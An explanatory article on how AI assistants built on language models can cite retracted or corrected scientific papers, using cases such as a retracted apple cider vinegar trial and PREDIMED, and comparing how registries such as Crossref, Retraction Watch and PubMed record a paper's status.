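# Checking whether sources still stand: retractions, corrections and AI answers

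## How a paper's status changes, and where an AI system could notice

AI assistants built on large language models now answer many questions by fetching, summarising and citing documents. Some of these documents are scientific papers, whose standing can change after publication. A journal may correct a paper, attach a warning to it, or retract it, which means formally declaring that nobody should rely on it any longer. Public databases record these changes in a form that software can read. They include Crossref, where scholarly publishers register their papers; PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature; and the Retraction Watch Database, which grew out of a news site about retractions. Even an AI system with access to these records can include invalid papers in its answers, because each of the several steps between the record and the answer can go wrong.

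### From publication to answer: a trial of apple cider vinegar

On 12 March 2024 the journal *BMJ Nutrition, Prevention & Health* published a clinical trial of apple cider vinegar for weight loss. Abou-Khalil, Andary and El-Hayek (2024), in *Apple cider vinegar for weight management in Lebanese adolescents and young adults*, reported on 120 overweight and obese people aged 12 to 25. Three groups of 30 drank 5, 10 or 15 millilitres of vinegar in water every morning for twelve weeks, and a fourth group drank a placebo. Average weight fell by 5.1 to 7.4 kilograms in the vinegar groups and by 0.3 kilograms in the placebo group. The publisher, BMJ Group, issued a press release, and media abroad covered the finding widely.

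Doubts followed within weeks. James Heathers, a research integrity consultant, published a critique in May 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Study on apple cider vinegar for weight loss retracted* (2025). He pointed out that the groups had almost identical ages, heights and weights, which random assignment would rarely produce. He and two other researchers sent the journal a letter in June, which it printed the following February. In between, five critical responses appeared on the article's page, and two of the three authors published a defence of their methods. BMJ Group eventually referred the study to statisticians, who could not replicate the results and found multiple errors. The authors called these honest mistakes and agreed to the retraction, dated 23 September 2025, a little over eighteen months after publication. The journal posted no formal warning in the meantime, which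 one nutrition researcher told Retraction Watch was disappointing.

The journal announced the retraction in a separate notice, with the statisticians' report appended. A registry then has to link the notice to the paper. In Crossref's example for a different article, the notice's entry points to the retracted paper and lists the type of change, its date and who reported it. An entry for the vinegar trial would take the same form.

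The next stage is the search index, a stored collection of documents arranged for fast lookup. It holds each document as it stood when the software last collected it. A PDF of the vinegar trial downloaded on 27 April 2024 still presents vinegar as a promising treatment for obesity, because the retraction came almost seventeen months later. The PDF links to Crossmark, a Crossref service that displays a document's current status, but a program that only extracts the text won't retrieve that status. Summaries also circulate, such as the bullet points on the medical reference site epocrates, which include the trial's "significant reductions" in weight. BMJ Group was more thorough with its own publicity. The page of its original press release, *Apple cider vinegar aids weight management in obesity small clinical trial suggests*, now carries the text of the retraction announcement.

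Suppose someone now asks an AI assistant whether apple cider vinegar helps people lose weight. If the assistant's search returns the old PDF, it may well report the weight loss and cite the trial with a working link. The revised press release includes a warning, which the assistant would see if the search returned that instead. Unless the assistant checks the trial's status, its answer depends on which document ranked higher in the search.

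### What can happen to a published paper

A paper's status is its current standing, and most papers never change. A correction, which some journals call an erratum or a corrigendum, changes part of a paper and leaves the rest standing. A retraction is a publisher's formal statement that readers should no longer rely on the work. The text normally stays online, labelled as retracted. Removal takes down the text itself, for instance because it breaches a patient's privacy, and usually leaves the title and a short explanation in its place. Reinstatement reverses a retraction. Publishers announce a retraction, a correction or an expression of concern in a document called a notice.

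An expression of concern is a provisional warning that a journal usually issues while an inquiry is open. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, published guidance on these warnings in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE recommends one when the concerns are "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" but the editor cannot yet tell whether to correct or retract. COPE also recommends one when the inquiry will take several months. The vinegar trial seems to fit, though the guidance did not exist for most of that inquiry. Choosing between correction and retraction also takes judgement. Under the guidelines that COPE replaced in 2025, editors were not to retract a paper if its main findings remained reliable and a correction could deal with the errors.

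These terms are conventions. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (2024), from the US standards body NISO, recommends how publishers should communicate such changes, but every part of it is optional.

A dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate has involved nearly all of these changes. In 2000 a toxicology journal published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that the product Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Court documents released in 2017 showed that employees of Monsanto, the manufacturer, had written it without being named as authors. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) gives the sequence. In 2018 three other glyphosate papers co-written by Williams received an expression of concern and long corrections. The 2000 review carried no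 such notice until the journal retracted it in November 2025. In July 2026 Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called on the journal to reverse the retraction (*Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*), so the review's status may change again.

Software can follow these changes through a paper's DOI, or digital object identifier, a permanent code by which a publisher registers a document. The vinegar trial has the DOI 10.1136/bmjnph-2023-000823. The part before the slash identifies the registering publisher, and the publisher chooses the rest. A paper keeps its DOI when its web page moves and when the journal retracts it, so a program that has the code can look up the paper's status without matching titles or authors' names. For the same reason, a working DOI doesn't show that a paper still stands. The vinegar trial kept its DOI after the journal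 retracted it.

### How a paper gets into an AI answer

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training on an enormous body of text sets the billions of numbers behind those predictions, and the numbers then stay fixed until the developers train the model again. When the model answers without outside help, it cannot open any papers and relies on the traces its training text left in those numbers. A model whose training text stops in December 2024 may have absorbed a good deal of press coverage about vinegar and weight loss, but it cannot have absorbed the later retraction. Yuanxi Fu, an information scientist, makes this point about training cutoffs in MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025).

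Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents when a user asks a question. The system's builder first collects the documents and cuts them into passages. In a common design, software converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then stores the passage and its numbers in an index. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's context, which is the text the model receives as input. The model then writes an answer from the passages and marks which ones it used.

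The model doesn't have to write out the references in that last step. Aaron Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a system in which every passage has a unique code and the model writes only the code. An ordinary program checks that the code belongs to a passage the system retrieved, then replaces it with the full reference from the database, so the model can't make up an author or a year.

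A status check could happen at several points along this route. The builder could drop retracted papers from the index or label them. The label would have to be copied to every passage, because a passage taken from a paper's fourth page doesn't include a banner on its first. The software could instead query a registry after retrieval and put the result in the context, next to the passage. Or the program that fills in the references could look up each DOI just before the answer goes out. A check during indexing is only as current as the last rebuild of the index, whereas a lookup at the end can use the registry's current records.

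Tool use differs from RAG in what triggers the search. A basic RAG system retrieves passages once, before the model starts writing. In tool use, the model writes a request partway through its work, for example for a web search or a registry entry. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues, perhaps with another request. A model with access to a registry can therefore check a paper while answering, but it can also finish the answer without querying the registry. Tay mentions such connections to Crossref and PubMed, and is unsure whether developers could teach models to verify references through them as a librarian would. Many products combine the two methods, using tool calls to search a prebuilt index.

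### Whether a source exists, supports the claim and still stands

Complaints about AI citations tend to mix up three different faults. The cited work may not exist, which Tay calls a ghost reference. The work may exist but not say what the answer attributes to it, which Tay calls citation unfaithfulness. Or the work may say exactly that, but the journal has retracted it, which Tay calls a zombie citation.

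The vinegar trial shows how these checks differ. Suppose an answer cites it to say that a randomised trial in 2024 found weight loss in people who drank vinegar. The paper exists, its DOI leads to it, and it did report that finding. The answer fails only the check on whether the paper still stands. The code matching that Tay describes would miss the problem, and so would a program that compares the sentence with the paper's text. If anything, faithful quotation makes matters worse, because the more closely an answer follows a bad paper, the more of its error it repeats. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher who has studied the problem, told MIT Technology Review that in such cases the chatbot is "using a real paper, real material, to tell you something".

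Status records show only whether a paper still stands. They cannot show whether an AI answer represents a sound paper accurately, and what they imply about the truth of a paper's claims is a separate question.

### The argument for status checks

The claim that access to status records keeps AI answers off invalid sources rests on six premises.

1. The status is recorded. When a publisher retracts, corrects or warns about a document, a registry marks the right document with the right kind of change.
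2. The record is current. The change has reached the place where the AI system looks by the time someone asks the question.
3. The system consults it. Some part of the system, whether the index, the retrieval software or the model through a tool, actually reads the status of the documents it uses.
4. The model acts on it. With a retraction in its context, the model stops treating the paper as good evidence.
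5. The answer tells the reader. If the paper figures in the answer at all, the reader learns of its status.
6. The check reaches invalid work relied on indirectly. It catches a retracted finding that arrives inside another paper, one that is itself in good standing.

A failure in any one of the first five can defeat the whole process. A perfect registry is no use to a system that never queries it, and a query achieves little if the model reads "retracted" and carries on. Modest failure rates also add up. If each of the five held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59 times in a hundred. The figures are invented, but they show why we can't infer much about the final answers from good performance on just one of the five.

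An answer can be right even when a step in this chain is missing. If a builder deletes retracted papers from the index, the model doesn't need to react well to warnings about papers retrieved from it. An answer can also be right by luck, when the search happens to fetch a news story about the retraction. But leaving out a retracted paper doesn't always serve the reader. An assistant that omits the vinegar trial without comment gives a cleaner answer, but someone who read about the trial in a newspaper in 2024 will go on believing it.

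Indirect reliance needs its own premise because a paper can be in good standing while a study it relies on is not. Castagna, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Apple Cider Vinegar Intake on Body Composition in Humans*, pooled ten trials, including the retracted vinegar trial, and concluded that vinegar reduces body weight. Their literature search ended in March 2025, and their paper came out on 19 September, four days before the date on the trial's retraction. An assistant that cites this meta-analysis and looks up its DOI will get the status of the meta-analysis, but not of the trials it pooled.

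A registry can also record only what publishers have decided, and no improvement to the chain would change that. The editor who retracted the glyphosate review told Retraction Watch that the journal could have done so as early as 2017. In the meantime, the review kept gathering citations, some of them in Wikipedia. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, whose complaint led to the retraction, wrote in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that Wikipedia's editors had defended the citation partly because the journal had never retracted the paper. Wikipedia's editors were right about the paper's status, and for eight years an AI system that checked the same record would have reached the same result.

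## What a change of status says about a paper's claims

Wikipedia's editors treated the lack of a retraction as a reason to keep citing the glyphosate review. Concluding from a retraction that a paper's claims are false is just as unsafe. A retraction applies to a whole paper, which may make dozens of claims, and other studies may support some of them and contradict others.

How far a retraction should change readers' minds depends on the reason for it. A claim might seem as likely to be true as false until a study reports a result that would be four times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. The study moves the odds from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the journal retracts the study because the authors invented the data, readers should return to 50%, not drop to 20%, because invented data are evidence neither for nor against the claim. If the journal retracts it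 because the authors had already published the same study elsewhere, readers should stay at 80%. Only those who had mistaken the two papers for independent studies, and so reached 94%, should lower their estimate to 80%.

### Why journals retract papers

Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), a retraction may follow from misconduct or an honest mistake, and its purpose is not to punish the authors. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance* lists some grounds that concern the findings directly, such as clear evidence of fabrication or unreliable results. Others concern how the paper came about: plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, unethical research, compromised peer review, undisclosed conflicts of interest, or unverifiable author identities. A plagiarised result may still be correct if the original was.

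Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, counted the reasons for 12,651 apparent retractions, identified by matching the titles of retracted papers to entries in a collection of scientific texts used to train language models. Errors or unreliable results were a reason in 27% of cases, and a paper mill (a business that sells fabricated manuscripts) or manipulated peer review in 22%. Problems with images accounted for 17%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. These shares overlap because journals often give several reasons for a retraction. Plagiarism and duplication are common enough that a system that treats every retracted finding as false may dismiss many that nobody has disputed.

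Even a retraction for unreliable results may not be based on a finding about that particular paper. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions in the Retraction Watch Database and found a reason code for problems with results or conclusions on 39% of them. Well over half of these came from one publisher, Hindawi, which retracted papers in bulk after paper mills had exploited its journals. Without Hindawi, the share falls to about 22%. In a bulk retraction, editors mainly judge the process that a group of papers went through, so they may retract honest work too. Retraction Watch reports that COPE now recommends offering uninvolved authors a fresh review before the notices appear, and stating in each notice that the article belongs to an affected group.

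Some retraction notices give almost no reason for the retraction. The engineering society IEEE issued a fifth of the retractions that Oppenlaender studied, and it gave limited or no information in 9,526 of its 10,094. Such notices would give a program little basis for treating plagiarism differently from fabrication.

### How ten publishers use the labels

Publishers also differ in which label they use. Across the ten that Oppenlaender compared, expressions of concern make up 4.7% of the database entries. The share is 27.3% at SAGE, 15.4% at PLoS, close to 8% at Elsevier, Springer Nature and Taylor & Francis, 2.2% at Wiley, and below 0.5% at Hindawi, IOS Press and the computing society ACM. IEEE has one expression of concern and more than 10,000 retractions. Oppenlaender suggests that SAGE may warn readers on weaker evidence while it investigates. IEEE may have less need to, since its median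 retraction comes 41 days after publication, compared with more than four years at PLoS. Whatever the reason, the absence of a warning is more informative at SAGE than at a publisher that rarely issues one.

Corrections are harder to compare because the database isn't designed to cover minor ones. They make up 6.2% of PLoS's entries and none of ACM's.

Retraction rates run from 4 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. A publisher's rate depends on how hard it looks for bad work and how readily it acts, as well as on how much bad work it published, so these figures don't show that an Elsevier paper is eighty times as trustworthy. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Of its 354 retractions, 348 cite compromised peer review, nearly all from two conference proceedings that it retracted in 2021, and none cites plagiarism. Oppenlaender finds the high threshold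 a more likely explanation than ACM publishing less bad work or detecting less of it, though the data cannot settle the question. ACM also moves removed works to a private archive, so outsiders cannot tell what it has taken down. The absence of a retraction at ACM therefore seems to be weak evidence that a paper is sound.

### Where status and truth come apart

A retraction most clearly leaves a paper's claims intact when researchers published the same sound study twice. When *Fertility and Sterility* retracted a duplicate paper on premature ovarian failure, the journal's publisher stated that the decision "does not reflect on the scientific validity of the paper", as McCook reported in *Journal retracts duplicate publication*. An answer can cite the first paper for the same finding. Some retraction notices make that paper easy to find. *Retraction notice to "Cognition enhancing effects of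 Clausena lansium (Lour.) peel extract"* (2025), published in *Heliyon*, gives the DOI of the earlier version of a rat study by Phachonpai and Tongun.

At other times the original paper is hard to obtain. *Post retraction citations in context* describes an engineering paper that a journal retracted because the same text had appeared in a Chinese university journal in 1997. Researchers kept citing the retracted copy, possibly because they couldn't get the original. The 18 recent citing articles that were accessible all treated it positively or neutrally.

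PREDIMED, a Spanish diet trial, shows how one retraction can affect a paper's claims differently. In 2013 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published its results for 7,447 people at high risk of heart disease. Those assigned to a Mediterranean diet with extra olive oil or nuts had about 30% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than those advised to eat less fat. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist who screens trials for signs of faulty randomisation, later flagged the paper. According to KAZU's *Errors Trigger Retraction Of Study On Mediterranean Diet's Heart Benefits* (2018), the lead author carried out an audit and found that couples had received the same diet, and that an investigator at one of the 11 sites had put an entire village on one diet. In June 2018 the journal retracted the paper and published a replacement at the same time.

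In the replacement paper, *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet supplemented…*, Estruch and colleagues (2018) no longer assumed that everyone's diet had been assigned at random. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found hazard ratios of 0.69 with olive oil and 0.72 with nuts, meaning the serious events occurred at roughly 70% of the control group's rate. Leaving out 1,588 people whose assignment was doubtful gave similar results. The estimates hardly changed, but the authors dropped the claim that the diet had caused the difference.

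Experts disagree about how much of the trial's evidence still stands. Harvard's Nutrition Source, in *PREDIMED Study Retraction and Republication*, calls the overall conclusion largely unchanged and still describes the study as a randomised trial. Agarwal and Ioannidis (2019), in *PREDIMED trial of Mediterranean diet*, argue that it no longer was one, and that the known irregularities may not explain everything odd about the data. They also note that the new title doesn't identify the paper as a reanalysis. A review summarised in *Mediterranean-Style Diet for the Primary and Secondary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* found fewer strokes in the trial's diet groups but little or no effect on deaths. An assistant that replaced the 2013 reference with the 2018 one but kept the old sentence about what the diet does would still be overstating the evidence, even though the citation was now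 correct.

Work republished in a different journal can have two statuses. Kosmulski (2025) describes a paper on predatory publishing that *Scientometrics* retracted and its authors then published elsewhere. By April 2025 the retracted version had 49 citations and the new one had 20. A DOI lookup shows the retraction only for the *Scientometrics* version.

Corrections get less attention, but they can reverse an answer. Sofi, Dinu and colleagues (2016) issued one for the plan of a trial in which participants switched between a Mediterranean and a vegetarian diet, because a diagram swapped the two labels after the switch. The same error in a table of results would make the worse diet look better, in a paper that remains in good standing. A program can't tell from the label "corrected" how serious the error was. Science Editor's summary reserves corrections for small errors that leave the conclusions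 intact, but the publisher MDPI, in *Amending the Scientific Record*, also has "major corrections" for errors that could affect the scientific interpretation. A correction matters for an answer if it touches the passage the answer relies on.

An expression of concern may be the hardest status to interpret, especially an old one. COPE's guidance allows for concerns that are never resolved, and Retraction Watch notes that the warning can then be permanent. COPE had asked in a discussion document, *Expressions of Concern*, whether journals should distinguish interim warnings from final ones. Without that distinction, a reader cannot tell whether an inquiry is still running or ended without an answer.

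Waiting to see whether a flagged paper is retracted helps only to a limited extent. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found 40 papers that had received a correction or an expression of concern before their retraction. The median gap was 8.9 months and the longest was more than six years, but these figures leave out warnings that never led to a retraction. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, handles the uncertainty cautiously. In one review of fertility treatments, it plans to exclude seven retracted studies and list two under expressions of concern as "awaiting classification", according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them*.

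Retractions can be mistakes. In 2011, notices that mentioned only "copyright violation" replaced two papers by the physicist Max Planck. The Scientist's *Max Planck's Previously Retracted Papers Get Reinstated* (2026) recounts how Yves Gingras, a historian in Montreal, noticed them on a list of Nobel laureates with retractions and wrote about the puzzling case. In July 2026 the publisher, Springer Nature, restored both papers and attributed the retractions to human error. For more than fourteen years, an accurate status check would have flagged the two papers over an error that had nothing to do with their physics. Such reversals are rare. Oppenlaender counts 98 reinstatements at the ten publishers, 86 of them at Elsevier.

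The glyphosate review could become another. Borgert and colleagues object that the editor who retracted it did not mention an earlier investigation by New York Medical College, which had found no support for the ghostwriting allegations. If they are right, that bears on who wrote the review, not on whether glyphosate is safe.

Finally, some questions are about retracted papers. Before Carlisle turned to PREDIMED, he examined more than 160 trials by the anaesthesia researcher Yoshitaka Fujii and found it almost impossible that Fujii had assigned the patients at random. KAZU reports that journals had retracted more than 160 of Fujii's papers by 2018. An answer about how this fraud came to light needs to cite the retracted papers as evidence of what Fujii did. For medical questions, checking a paper's status may not be enough. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from a committee of medical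 journal editors, warns against assuming that a fraudulent author's earlier work is valid, so any Fujii paper that escaped retraction would still deserve suspicion.

### Excluding retracted work or showing it with its notice

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay recommends filtering out retracted papers by default, as the research assistants Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant do. The argument for this is strong, because findings that a journal has declared unreliable have no value as evidence, and a warning works only if it remains through every step to the final answer and the reader then takes it in. Excluding the papers avoids the risk that the warning is lost or missed, and loses little information when other studies address the same question. Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine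 significant impact* is stricter still, and tells authors who update a review to delete even a background citation of a retracted article, along with the accompanying text.

One reason to show retracted work is that some readers already believe the finding, as with the vinegar trial, and need to learn of the retraction. Leaving the work out also hides why it was retracted, so readers cannot tell a fabricated study from a duplicate whose finding stands. It makes mistakes harder to catch, too. Gingras could question the Planck retractions because they were visible on a list, and he would not have seen them in a system that silently dropped the papers. The ICMJE wants retracted articles to stay public and clearly labelled.

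Tay's own proposal combines the two by filtering out retracted work by default and offering an optional mode for historical questions, which marks each retracted work and gives the model its retraction notice. This seems right but incomplete, because someone asking about vinegar and weight loss wouldn't think to switch on a historical mode. It would be better to bar unreliable papers from supporting any claim, but still mention one, with its status, when the question concerns it or the reader has probably heard of it. The system would have to guess which papers readers have heard of, and press coverage is a reasonable clue.

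The table applies this rule to each status.

| Status | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | Use the paper, and weigh it against other studies as usual. |
| Corrected | Use the corrected version. Mention the correction if it changes the point at issue. |
| Under an expression of concern | Report uncertainty, with the date of the warning, and look for independent evidence. |
| Retracted for unreliable findings, or without a clear reason | Exclude it as evidence. Mention it with a warning if the reader asks about it or probably knows it. |
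| Retracted as a duplicate or for plagiarism | Cite the original publication if that still stands, and count the study once. |
| Retracted and republished | Use the new version and its revised claims, and tell the reader that it replaces a retracted one. |
| Removed | Exclude it as evidence, since readers can no longer check the text. If asked about it, explain that the publisher removed it. |
| Reinstated | Use the paper as before. Mention the retraction only if its history matters to the question. |

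## Where status is recorded, and how far the registries agree

A system can follow rules like these only if it can find out a paper's status. The publisher usually states the status on the paper's web page, but stored copies, like the old PDF of the vinegar trial, often don't show that it has changed. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a study of emergency medicine in which only 39% of the retracted publications had a watermark. Programs therefore rely on registries, and much of the disagreement between registries comes from the different ways they collect their entries.

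### How entries reach the registries

Crossref originally depended on publishers alone for retraction data. When a journal retracts a paper, its publisher is supposed to register the notice with Crossref and link it to the paper. Many publishers have left the link out or supplied it inconsistently. An article in Science Editor (2024) called the resulting data "markedly incomplete" and warned readers not to assume that a paper stands just because Crossref lists no retraction.

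Retraction Watch looks for cases itself rather than relying on publishers to report them. Its database launched in 2018, and its staff built it by searching PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus (the last two require subscriptions) for labels such as "retracted publication" and words such as "withdrawn". They add cases from publishers' websites, misconduct reports and readers' tips. Someone checks each case by hand and enters it as a retraction, an expression of concern, a correction or a reinstatement. The reasons for each case are chosen from a list, which had 111 codes when Oppenlaender downloaded the database in February 2026. Retraction Watch said that year that the database held over 64,000 retractions.

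Crossref has owned both registries since September 2023. According to *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), an announcement carried by the European Association of Science Editors, the agreement keeps the data open to everyone. Retraction Watch continues to fill the database, and publishers still register their notices directly with Crossref. Crossref first offered the database separately, then later added the entries to its API, the interface through which programs query its records.

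PubMed gives a retracted paper the publication type "Retracted Publication" and the retraction notice the type "Retraction of Publication", so a program can tell them apart. Europe PMC, another free index of biomedical literature, uses the same labels. Because PubMed mainly covers biomedicine, it will normally not include a retracted paper on bridge design or labour economics.

OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work launched in January 2022, takes much of its data from Crossref, and many research tools are built on it. OpenAlex records a paper's status in a single true-or-false field, "is_retracted", which cannot show that a paper has been corrected or is under an expression of concern.

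For a long time, publishers and indexes had no common rules for recording a paper's status. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, recommendations from a project led by Jodi Schneider at the University of Illinois, found no industry-wide standards and called for a systematic approach across publishers, indexes and search engines. NISO's optional 2024 recommendations fill part of the gap, but they cover retractions, removals and expressions of concern, not ordinary corrections.

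### Inside a Crossref record

When Crossref announced that its API now included Retraction Watch's entries, it showed part of the record for a retraction notice (DOI 10.1177/17588359231172420) as an example. The record's status information is in a field called "update-to", which lists the documents that the notice changes and has two entries in this case.

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
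| DOI of the document changed | 10.1177/1758835920922055 | 10.1177/17588359231172420 |
| Type | retraction | retraction |
| Date | 22 April 2023 | 22 April 2023 |
| Source | publisher | retraction-watch |
| Record number | none | 44124 |

The source field shows who reported the retraction. A program can use the record number to look up the reasons for the retraction in Retraction Watch's file, since the Crossref record doesn't give them. Both parties reported this retraction, so it has two entries, and a program that only counted entries would count it as two retractions.

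The two entries name different documents as retracted. The publisher's entry correctly links the notice to a separate paper. The Retraction Watch entry gives the notice's own DOI, so a program that used it as written would mark the notice itself as retracted. This may be an error in the printed example, where the second DOI also lacks a quotation mark. Even so, a program that reads such records needs a way to handle cases where two sources identify different documents as retracted.

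The link is also inconvenient to use because it is in the notice's record, while an AI system usually starts with the paper. One solution is to use the API to request every record whose update type is "retraction" and list the DOIs those records point to. The system can then look up each paper in that list.

### How often the registries agree

Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources*, merged the lists of retracted publications from Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Only 1,593 of the 49,924 DOIs in the merged list (3%) were on all four lists.

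That figure overstates how much the registries disagree, because Scopus and Web of Science cover only selected publications and can't mark a paper they don't cover. A fairer count includes only documents that one source marks as retracted and another covers without marking. There were 10,512 of these, or 21%. Of the documents it covered that at least one source marked as retracted, Scopus left 32% unmarked, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science.

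*Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, by Salami, McCumber and Schneider, extended the comparison to eleven sources. The preprint covered 85,392 items. The 2026 version covers 83,317, according to Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a study by a group that builds open data models for public registers. Only 41 items are marked as retracted in all eleven sources, and 92.64% show some disagreement. The figure of 41 is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the eleven include an engineering index and an earth sciences index, and hardly any paper belongs in every one. The 92.64% is more worrying because the researchers compared sources only on items they cover, although disagreement also becomes more likely as sources are added.

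The Tesseract Academy made its own count in August 2026 and found 60,247 documents marked as retracted by Retraction Watch and 78,907 by Crossref. Both marked the same 58,449 documents, which is 72% of those that either one marked. According to the group, the two datasets come from one organisation.

Some of the 72% agreement comes from comparing Retraction Watch's data with a copy of itself, because Crossref's API already contained Retraction Watch's entries by August 2026. The published count doesn't separate Crossref's entries by source, but the agreement between Retraction Watch and publishers' own deposits is probably lower. The count is more useful for showing where the two differ. Crossref marked 20,458 documents that were missing from Retraction Watch, and most of those marks must have come from publishers. Some will be retractions that Retraction Watch overlooked and others will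 be mistakes, but the count doesn't show how many of each.

### Retracted papers without a mark

Caitlin Bakker, a librarian at the University of Regina who chaired the NISO committee, has tested how well databases mark papers known to be retracted. She described one study in Retraction Watch's interview *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’*. Her team searched 11 resources, including PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science, for 441 retracted public health papers from the Retraction Watch Database. They found over 2,800 records of these papers, and fewer than half of the records identified the paper as retracted. Less than 5% of the papers were marked as retracted in every resource that listed them.

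The label also appeared in different fields within a single database: the title for one paper, the abstract for another, and some other field for a third. A program that reads only one field will miss labels in the others, though a careful human reader might notice them.

In a later and much larger test, the share of retraction records that could be found varied widely by database. Bakker, Reardon and colleagues, in *Evaluating Approaches for Identifying Retracted Articles and Retraction Notices*, started from 43,544 retracted publications and 27,755 notices listed by Retraction Watch. In August 2024 they checked eight health databases for these records, then measured recall, the share of the records in each database that a given method found. When they used the database's own labels, recall was 94.6% in PubMed and 94.5% in Ovid Medline, which holds much the same literature. It was 40.6%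 in Embase.com, a large biomedical index, and 34% in the psychology index PsycINFO.

The better of two purpose-built search strategies did well in nearly every database, with recall between 74.6% and 96.9%. So the poorly labelled databases often had the information somewhere in the record, but not where a simple filter would look. The reference list came from Retraction Watch, so the test can't identify retractions missing from Retraction Watch.

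Bakker and colleagues also tested EndNote and Zotero, two programs that store researchers' references and warn about retracted ones. Recall rarely exceeded 64%. Both programs use Retraction Watch's data, and the test measured them against Retraction Watch's own list, so gaps in the registry were probably not the cause of the misses. More likely, the programs failed to match the stored references to their entries in the registry.

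Records without a DOI are hard to match. Sebo and Sebo gave up on automatic matching in a comparison of three registries because the same title could appear in capitals, with different punctuation, or with "retracted" added at either end. Other details can also be wrong. In a smaller study, *Assessing database accuracy for article retractions*, Sebo and Sebo (2025) checked the entries for 35 retracted articles in general medicine. Retraction Watch's data had errors for 16 of the articles, including seven wrong publication years and six misspelled or incomplete author lists. PubMed's data had none. A program that requires the year and authors to match exactly would miss some of these articles.

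Even identifiers aren't fully reliable. McCumber (2025), in *Data for Appendix 7 PMID Duplication in the Union List*, documents items in the eleven-source comparison that had duplicated PubMed identifiers after the researchers used DOIs to add PubMed as a source.

A program can also lose entries by requesting too many at once, because PubMed's interface for programs returns at most 10,000 items per query. The eleven-source comparison searched PubMed for retracted publications from 2020 to 2024. The search matched 10,199 items, and the last 199 were left out of the analysis. *An attempt to identify 199 PubMed items* (McCumber, 2025) describes the later effort to work out which ones they were. Specialists in retraction data made this mistake, and a developer who downloads the list once for an AI product could easily do the same without noticing.

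For a narrow topic, the number of retracted papers found can depend heavily on the registry searched. Demircioğlu (2025), in *Retractions of publications in radiomics*, looked for retracted papers on the automated measurement of features in medical scans. On the same day in October 2025, PubMed returned 13 retracted papers, OpenAlex 10, Web of Science 9 and Crossref 8. Scopus returned 82 when the search covered every field and 5 when it covered only titles, abstracts and keywords. Merging the results gave 93 papers, of which 20 were original radiomics studies. Most of the 93 were therefore on other subjects, and a system that treated any one of the smaller counts as complete could have missed some of the 20.

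Labelling shows little sign of having improved. A 2021 check of 150 retracted articles, *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, found a retraction label on all 150 in PubMed, but on only half of those in Scopus and 59% of those in Web of Science. CINAHL, a nursing index, labelled none of the 23 it held. Bakker told Retraction Watch that in about eight years of working on the problem she had seen more interest in solving it, but no meaningful improvement for people searching the literature.

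### Marks on the wrong documents

Some of the disagreement arises because a registry wrongly marks an item as retracted. Schneider and colleagues examined 201 items from their merged list by hand and found that only 115 were retracted papers. Another 59 (29%) were retraction notices. A notice is itself a valid document, so an index is right to leave it unmarked, but the 21% disagreement includes such cases.

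Crossref seemed the most likely source of disagreement between the registries. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Phrases Among Different Journals in Crossref Data* (Si, Salami and Schneider, 2025) examines 9,937 DOIs that only Crossref marked as retracted, many of them probably notices or corrections. The related *Dataset on tracking the data quality landscape of retracted papers* (Salami, 2025) describes a sample of 925 DOIs that only Crossref marked, which the researchers checked against publishers' websites. The Tesseract Academy reports that 661 of these (71%) were notices.

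Its own figure for Crossref is far lower. Of 19,803 documents that Europe PMC labels as notices, Crossref marked only 181, under 1%, as retracted research. The two results are compatible because they come from different samples. The 925 came from April 2023 data and from marks that no other registry shared, where one would expect more errors. The 19,803 are biomedical notices in general. Salami (2025), in *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023*, also lists 208 Crossref marks that had disappeared by July 2024, although Crossref still covered the documents. A system using an old copy of the data would still have those marks.

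OpenAlex has had two problems. In the first, from 22 December 2023 to 19 March 2024, it marked a paper as retracted whenever Crossref's experimental data listed any update to it, although that data distinguished retractions from corrections and expressions of concern. In *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024) noticed that one of the most cited "retracted" papers was the 2020 description of a PCR test for the virus that causes COVID-19. The journal had corrected that paper but never retracted it. OpenAlex fixed about 2,300 false records after they reported the problem, but the error had already spread to other services, and two complete copies of the database released in early 2024 still contain it.

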